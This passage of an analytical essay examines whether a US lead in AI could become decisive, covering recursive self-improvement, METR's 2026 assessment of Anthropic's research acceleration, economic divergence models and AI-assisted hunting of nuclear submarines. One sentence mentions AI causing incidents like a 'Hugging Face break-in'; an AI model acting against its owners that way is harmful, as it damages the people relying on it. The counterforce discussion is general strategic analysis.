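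David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, treats the small US lead as a reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

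A larger lead might not change the argument. The widest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months, which is within Anthropic's target range, but American developers did not use it to slow down. They had less reason to slow down then, because models were much less dangerous.

Governments could make the question easier by first deciding how much to slow down. For example, a year at half speed would cut a nine-month lead to three months, and they could then ask whether three months was enough. That would depend on what they feared China might do with equal or better models. They would also have to consider how China would respond to a much larger American lead, a question Bauschard (2026) raises against Amodei in *The Race to What?*. Beijing might act before the gap grew that large if it expected the United States to use such a lead against China.

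## How automated AI research could widen or close a lead

The value of a lead of a few months depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, such as proposing methods, writing code and running experiments. This creates a feedback loop, because better models do more of the research that produces the next models. The loop could widen a lead, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. It could also reduce the number of months separating the leader from its rivals, because their research would speed up too.

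Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes gradual progress toward full automation. Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their editors. Coding agents later edited whole files, and today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible last stage, agents would build and train new models themselves. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", and many writers call it recursive self-improvement.

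### The returns parameter

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research and its stock of chips stays fixed. The company can still improve its software by making its algorithms and data more efficient. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling takes more research than the last, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.

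The returns parameter, r, describes which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If S is software efficiency and E is total research effort to date, then

S ∝ E^r

To double S, the company has to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

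2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows.

The table shows five doublings of efficiency, a 32-fold gain, when the first doubling takes six months. The last column compares the leader with a follower that has the same number of chips, starts seven months later and copies nothing. In every case, the leader is about 2.2 times as efficient as the follower when the follower starts.

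| r | Months for the fifth doubling | Months for all five | Leader's efficiency advantage after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 186 | 1.04-fold |
| 0.8 | 12 | 44 | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 2.2-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 20 | 5.5-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 17 | 8.6-fold |

The follower stays exactly seven months behind. The amount of progress in those seven months grows over time when r is above 1 and shrinks when r is below 1. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. This requires r to stay above 1 for a long time, but r could fall as good ideas run out. Duplicated work also lowers r, because twice as many AI researchers then produce less than twice as much.

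A leader with more chips can gain time as well as efficiency. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, a rival with a seventh of the leader's chips, working alone, would need 84 months to make the discoveries the leader made in 12. If research speed grows only with the square root of the number of chips, the rival would need about 32 months.

Both figures imply a much longer delay than the nine months the ordinary lead formula gives for a 7-to-1 ratio. The formula assumes both sides' methods improve at the same rate, regardless of how many chips each side has. Fully automated research would make that assumption false, because the side with more chips would also discover methods faster. The rival would then save years, rather than months, by copying those methods.

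### Whether experiments keep chips scarce

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and people disagree about how tightly experiments would limit them. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone still has to train models to find out which changes work. If AI makes a share a of a project u times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

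1 / (1 − a + a/u)

If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

Developers already spend much of their research compute on experiments, which suggests that this limit matters. Small tests can't always replace large ones either.

Good researchers waste fewer experiments, and AI systems could do the same by catching errors before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and learning more from each result. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. How much this helps depends on whether useful experiments stay the same size or have to grow with frontier models.

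If the need to run experiments keeps chips scarce, a compute-rich leader can test more ideas than its rivals, but its progress cannot accelerate indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. A compute-poor rival cannot compensate by adding AI researchers, so export controls remain effective. Leaks about which experiments succeeded become especially valuable to that rival.

If automated researchers need few experiments to make progress, they could advance AI very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The leader could still run more of them because it would have more chips. But a rival that stole the leader's model could start the same process on its own smaller stock and continue even if it could get no new chips. The rival could overtake the leader if the leader chose to hold back its own automated research.

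### Kokotajlo's argument about fast progress

Kokotajlo made the best-known case that faster progress makes a short lead more dangerous in a 2019 essay. He adopted Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that, at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would cover as much progress as 30 years did then.

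No country achieved such a lead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its early technology from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could do better because leaks depend on people, and spies would still need time to be hired, gain trust and rise through an organisation, however fast the research moved. A single company also has fewer secrets to guard than an entire economy and would need to guard them for a much shorter time.

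In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months. If progress runs 10 times faster than before, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, and at 100 times faster it equals 50 years. Kokotajlo put the equivalent at 15 to 150 years, which would require progress to run 30 to 300 times faster. By his standard, a decisive lead must equal at least 30 years of progress at the old pace, so a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress ran at least 60 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

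Skeptics often cited Christiano and objected that the leader's rivals would speed up too. Kokotajlo replied that a leader could use everyone else's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it would not need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He also expected investors or a government to support a project that kept its discoveries off the market for a few years.

### The flaw he conceded

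In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader is six months ahead and everyone starts to innovate 10 times faster, its rivals can discover the ideas that make up that lead in about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need to hold back ideas that would have taken five years to discover at the old pace.

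Public discoveries make it very hard for a project to stay years ahead if it makes only a small part of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo compares two competing projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, representing public discoveries, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

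His revised view was that a decisive advantage is unlikely if acceleration is spread across many projects, but might not be if it is concentrated in one. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano, who already accepted that a major power could gain a war-winning lead, expected such leads to take less and less time to build as progress accelerated.

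Neither version of Kokotajlo's model accounts for compute. Both treat competitors as equally equipped, whereas a leader with seven times the compute can progress faster and extend its lead in time as well as in capability. Rivals also learn less from the leading companies' discoveries than they did in 2019, because those companies now keep more of them to themselves, although the models they sell still help programmers at rival companies.

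### What Anthropic and METR measured in 2026

Most of the evidence about automated research in 2026 comes from Anthropic, either directly or through METR.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research led by Claude, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8-fold | Anthropic |
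| Staff productivity with AI, October 2026 | about 12-fold | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of benchmark gains since October 2025 | 1.9-fold | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The first three figures are self-reported, and none of them measures how fast the models improved. People also still supervised the work that Claude "led." Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027, possibly reaching near-full automation by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecast and finds it plausible. But the forecast extends a short, steep trend, and the last parts of a job may be the hardest to automate.

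An increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold increase in code would imply about researchers' output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. But agents may well write longer code, which would violate that assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

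People's estimates of their own productivity are even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR suspected even the lower figures were too high. Also, a researcher who works 12 times as fast on half of a project, and at the usual speed on the rest, finishes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

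In the public version of a risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public claim that Anthropic's pace had not doubled therefore depended on a very small margin.

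In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR considered the public report an understatement overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

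The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and examined scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

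That estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz adds that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

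METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI mostly assisted people, who still directed the work. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, doubling the pace of capability gains would require effective compute to grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If raw compute still grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold.

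Such a large jump in efficiency is a reason to suspect that the index exaggerates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two cautions from METR that support this suspicion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which developers can train for most directly, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. At the lower estimate of 1.4, efficiency would have to improve about ninefold a year, which is easier to believe.

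METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress within 12 months. This counts somewhat against the view that the need to run experiments will soon stall automated research. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its final assessment.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic has methods that rivals could use but have not yet discovered.

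Before METR's assessment appeared, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in Lambert's podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026) that the figures Anthropic and OpenAI had published were not strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The figure he found most striking was that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had doubled every month. Even that growth might partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT, which the figure left out.

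### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The feedback measured so far is too weak to turn a lead of months into a decisive one by itself. Suppose a leader seven months ahead doubles its pace while its follower continues as before. After a year, the follower would need 19 months to match the leader's newest model. If the follower had sped up by 50% at the same time as the leader, it would need just under nine months, and if it had also doubled its pace, it would need three and a half months.

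The gap between American and Chinese models has grown less than it would have if only the Americans had sped up. If the American pace had doubled in October 2025 while China's stayed the same, a seven-month lag would have grown to about ten and a half months by December 2026. ChinaTalk estimated the lag that month at only about nine months, even with unreleased models included. Chinese developers may have sped up too, or the acceleration may have been mostly at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October, so some of its gains had not yet appeared in public comparisons.

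A doubling of the pace of research also does not show that r is above 1. Going from almost no AI assistance to a great deal of it speeds up research even if each later improvement contributes less than the one before. To estimate r, we would need to know whether progress kept accelerating once AI did nearly all the research. The best argument for taking such acceleration seriously is how soon it might arrive. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could get in the way.

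A leader might fully automate its research seven months before a follower does. The table shows what the leader could gain in that time on a fixed stock of chips if the first doubling of efficiency took two months. The last column converts the gain into months of progress at the earlier rate of 15-fold growth in effective compute a year.

| r | Gain in efficiency in seven months | Equivalent months of earlier progress |
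|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 7 |
| 1 | 11-fold | 11 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | 17 |
| 2 | over 1,000-fold | over 30 |

If r is 1 or below, the leader would make at most 11 months' worth of progress in those seven months, and a rival could recover most of that by copying. If r is 2, the leader would complete ten doublings before its rival had started, leaving the rival years behind. Nobody has measured r for research done mostly by AI, so it is unknown whether such acceleration would last for ten doublings or stop after one.

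## How a lead could compound through economic growth

A lead in AI could also compound through the wider economy, even if AI never took over AI research. A country that uses better AI earns more, and it can spend some of the extra income on chips, data centres and further development. The economist Tobias Sytsma models this feedback in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, his 2026 report for RAND. He defines such an advantage as one that feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn its greater resources into political or military power.

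### The gaps between leader and follower

Sytsma compares two economies, each of which could be a country or a bloc. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

The technology gap, x, describes how productive each side's technology is, and the deployment gap, z, how widely each side uses AI. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI. The capital gap, k, covers other machinery and buildings. Together they determine the gap in income per person, y:

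y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The 0.3 is roughly capital's share of income in rich countries today.

The leader starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps follow four equations:

dx/dt = λ_x x + βz

dz/dt = λ_z z + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ_h h + μy

dk/dt = δ(y − k)

Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes when nothing else affects it. If λ_x is −0.14, for example, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. β measures how much a country improves its technology by using AI at scale, ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The τ term holds deployment back when deployment outgrows the hardware. The leader then improves its technology and income only through the AI it can run, so h replaces z in those two equations.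 In the last equation, other capital catches up with income gradually, but Sytsma also runs a version in which it adjusts at once.

### Why no intelligence explosion is necessary

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when two conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ

In what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. The product βρ is the strength of this loop, and the product λ_x λ_z is the strength of the forces that close the gaps, such as copying.

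In one of Sytsma's examples, λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. When the technology and deployment gaps are both 0.1, a lead of about 10 percent, copying reduces each gap at a rate of 0.02 a year, but the loop increases it at a rate of 0.09. Both gaps therefore grow even though the follower keeps copying.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, corresponds to a positive λ_x in the model. The technology gap then widens on its own, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. The example shows that a lead can also compound when λ_x is negative.

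A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but may not stop it, because the leader can use its higher income to build more. If other capital adjusts at once, the gaps still grow when

βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

In Sytsma's example, λ_h is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps grow at about 15 percent a year instead of 70 percent. Sytsma describes the hardware as a moat because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as fast.

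### What the simulations found

Most of these parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start out equal, reaching that ratio in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A leader that far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, which would be ten times the follower's entire income.

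| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gaps tend to close | 21% |
| Gaps tend to grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income averaged only about 30 percent higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow capital adjustment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast adjustment. But the share of runs in which gaps tended to close stayed between 20 and 24 percent throughout.

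Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in another 80, and the flywheel alone produced it in only 2, because growing deployment usually hits a hardware limit. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

The 51 percent figure depends heavily on how often Sytsma assumed an intelligence explosion. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. About 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who gave a positive λ_x a 10 percent chance but accepted Sytsma's other assumptions would expect a 100-fold gap in about 13 percent of runs.

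The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up software progress, then assumed that a quarter of the speedup would remain as a lead after rivals had copied what they could.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's supplies of advanced chips and other hardware, which slows the leader's research and its use of AI. In ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

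| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma defined denial as a small reduction in λ_x. Even the strong version lowers λ_x by only 0.06, while λ_x can be as high as 0.50. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might work better.

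Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The intelligence explosion runs support this. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps when the follower acted early, twice as many as when it acted at the fivefold gap. In the other runs, force mattered a great deal, and strong denial at the fivefold gap worked about three times as often as weak denial. A moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective in these runs.

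Sytsma does not model whether the follower could carry out these policies. China, for example, has little control over American companies' supply of AI chips. The United States can restrict China's supply, but it is the leader, so such restrictions widen the gap.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how much extra AI can add to output, and the feedback through deployment weakens. He also models imperfect substitution and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. Imperfect substitution can widen or narrow the income gap, depending on how much AI each side already uses.

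Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), suggests that the final stage of automation matters most. It compared economies that use autonomous AI agents with ones that use AI only as a tool. Economies in which agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce had a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045, close to the 26 points a year that a 100-fold gap requires. Partial integration produced smaller gains.

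The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want. If a leader's AI caused incidents like the Hugging Face break-in across its economy, the leader might have to stop using some of that AI. It would then lose income and the chance to learn from deployment, and it would lose more of both if it had deployed AI more widely.

The feedback strengths stay constant in each run, so nothing stops a widening gap from growing forever. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model includes only two economies and no trade in goods, so it cannot show whether other countries would help the follower.

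### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Trade is central to Davidson's analysis, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. Davidson thinks growth could become faster than exponential once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. Today a country cannot turn extra output directly into extra workers, but it could then use that output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce the output to build still more. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

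A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = 0.1Y²

where Y is the size of the economy and t is time in years. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is 0.1Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If it starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t)

Suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
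|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 4.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

The smaller economy would take five years to reach size 2, so it is always five years behind. The larger economy pulls away because growth speeds up, so a five-year lead means a larger and larger gap in output. The equation cannot describe real growth for long, since it gives the larger economy infinite output in year five, but the ratio between the two economies becomes extreme well before then. In Davidson's own example, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would allow seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much.

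### Trade

Smaller economies can outgrow the largest one by trading with each other and growing as a single unit. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If growth depended on size and the rest of the world traded freely, the other 75 percent would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade and still pull ahead.

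Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 72 percent. This is weak support, because Britain took four centuries to go from 1 percent to only 8 percent. The United States and its main allies together are a more plausible candidate, since Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to just over 50 percent today.

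Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output by two-thirds, though a gradual separation would do less damage. Even after a sudden break, the leader would keep its majority share of output, and it might recover quickly if output was doubling every year or faster.

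Members of a winning bloc might also hesitate because some of their partners could later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent it from splitting.

### The spread of technology

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. AI companies would have strong reasons to help technology spread. American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Both sides would profit, but the robots and the experience of making them would be in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside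 the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing with advanced AI to happen there too.

For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks this would take a very large and well-coordinated effort. He considers such an effort most likely if a US-led bloc tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls.

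Kokotajlo thinks technology would spread too slowly for rivals to catch up. He argued earlier that spies do not speed up when AI does, and he applies the same argument to engineers who take apart a rival's products. Suppose engineers need two years to work out how a product is made and start producing their own version. If the leader's technology improves 100 times as fast as technology does today, it will have advanced by the equivalent of 200 years at today's pace by the time they finish.

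Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI as well. If it made them 100 times as fast, they would finish in about a week, and the leader would have made only two years' worth of ordinary progress by then, as it would today. If their weaker AI made them only 10 times as fast, they would need about ten weeks, and the leader would have made 20 years' worth of progress.

The disagreement therefore depends on how good the followers' AI is. Kokotajlo expects AI from six months earlier to be nearly useless during very fast progress. Davidson expects improvement in AI software to eventually slow. Followers could then get models about as good as the leader's while the slower work of building factories and robots was still under way. If today's gap of months persists and research does not accelerate enormously, Davidson is probably right that followers will keep up by copying.

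### Unclaimed resources and a single company

Davidson's second argument is that a country could outgrow the others by taking resources nobody controls yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could dwarf every economy that depended on this planet. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, since the others would have good reason to compete for them.

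A country could make a temporary lead permanent even if it took only a share of space resources proportional to its share of world output. It might reach 90 percent of world output because its technology was ahead, then lose that position when technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. But if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, other countries could not gain them by improving their technology.

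Davidson also thinks it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would control nearly all of the world's intellectual work, but it would still need factories and machines. He estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled only once a year, as Davidson first estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later judged the faster rate more plausible, because the company might start building only after its AI had improved much further.

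### How slow adoption changes the picture

Sytsma's and Davidson's arguments both depend on economies adopting AI quickly. Sytsma estimates how fast followers close a deployment gap from smartphone ownership, which took four years to rise from 10 to 50 percent of people. He found no historical data for β and ρ, the strengths of the flywheel, so he drew both at random from 0 to 1. If copying halves the technology gap in five years and the deployment gap in four, the product of the two catch-up rates, λ_x λ_z, is only about 0.024. Nearly 90 percent of random draws of β and ρ have a larger product, so the flywheel would sustain itself in most simulations if hardware were plentiful.

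The real values of β and ρ could be much lower, judging by how AI benefits its users. The users METR surveyed estimated that AI had raised the value of their work much less than it had raised their speed, and companies have to reorganise before faster employees increase the company's income. If β and ρ were both 0.1, their product would be 0.01 and the gaps would close.

Current investment also looks too low for the hardware moat to work by itself. The five large American technology companies are projected to invest $764 billion in 2026, about 3 percent of American output, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.03 on Sytsma's scale. If the technology gap would otherwise halve in five years and the hardware gap in three and a half, β would have to be about 0.8 for the gaps to grow. At that value, a country with twice as much AI in use would add more than 70 percent to its technology lead each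 year from experience alone. Investment could rise, however, and Sytsma's range goes up to 10 percent of output, a level he compares to wartime mobilisation.

Construction time is a particular problem for Davidson's argument. By Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Even if each chip factory took only 2.5 years, doubling their number every year would require builders to start nearly six times as many factories each year as existed at the start of that year. Robots might build much faster, but they would have to be manufactured first.

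Slow adoption does not necessarily help followers, because they may adopt even more slowly. In a model by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, automating a task pays once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so places with cheaper labour for the same output automate later. If the cost of machines halved every year, a country whose labour cost a quarter as much would automate each task two years later, which could be a large gap during very fast growth. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although Mali could in principle have copied two centuries of British inventions. But that divergence required a growth difference of only about 0.7 percentage points a year, far below the 26 points in Sytsma's extreme runs.

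The country with the best models may also not use AI the most. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to build AGI first. American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and a follower can likewise earn money from AI it did not develop. In Sytsma's model, China could build an advantage through deployment and hardware even while its AI models trailed, though it would first have to overcome its shortage of chips.

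How quickly existing companies adopt AI would matter less if the leader could bypass them by building its own factories. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could do this within months, using income from software and inventions to buy materials and labour. Davidson doubts it could replace companies like ASML that quickly, because much of what they know is in their employees' heads and their machines took years to accumulate. These companies could also demand a large share of the profits for their help, or wait a few months and work with the follower.

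## Whether a lead could overcome military retaliation and sabotage

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy gave the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic power, but they cannot make it give up anything it cares about deeply, because it has nuclear weapons. That gap is ten times the one Sytsma treats as extreme. Between nuclear powers, Winter-Levy said, disputes depend less on which side is stronger than on which will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to impose its will abroad.

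A nuclear-armed rival is therefore the hardest test of whether a lead in AI is decisive. The leading country can lose battles in an ordinary war and still win, but against a nuclear power it has to prevent nearly all retaliation, because a few warheads could destroy its largest cities. It could try to destroy the weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles in flight or disable the systems that transmit the order to fire.

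### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Undersea drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

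Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most of today's drones cannot stay out for long. Russian and Chinese submarines generally patrol near home, where their navies can remove or jam an enemy's sensors. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

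Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, are a better target for AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where a launcher might be. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres ten minutes after the last sighting, and within an area 36 times as large after an hour.

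This calculation also shows why simple countermeasures work. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the area quadruples. Lalwani adds that defenders can hang netting over roads and build decoy trucks, neither of which requires advanced AI.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the cost of finding submarines and mobile missile launchers has protected them more than physics has. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A leader could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the oceans and roads almost continuously. It could also add satellites with lasers, which can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and drones to track them.

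The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall to between a third and a fifth of its present level. Some of that cost could fall, since a $100,000 instrument that measures a satellite's orientation may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

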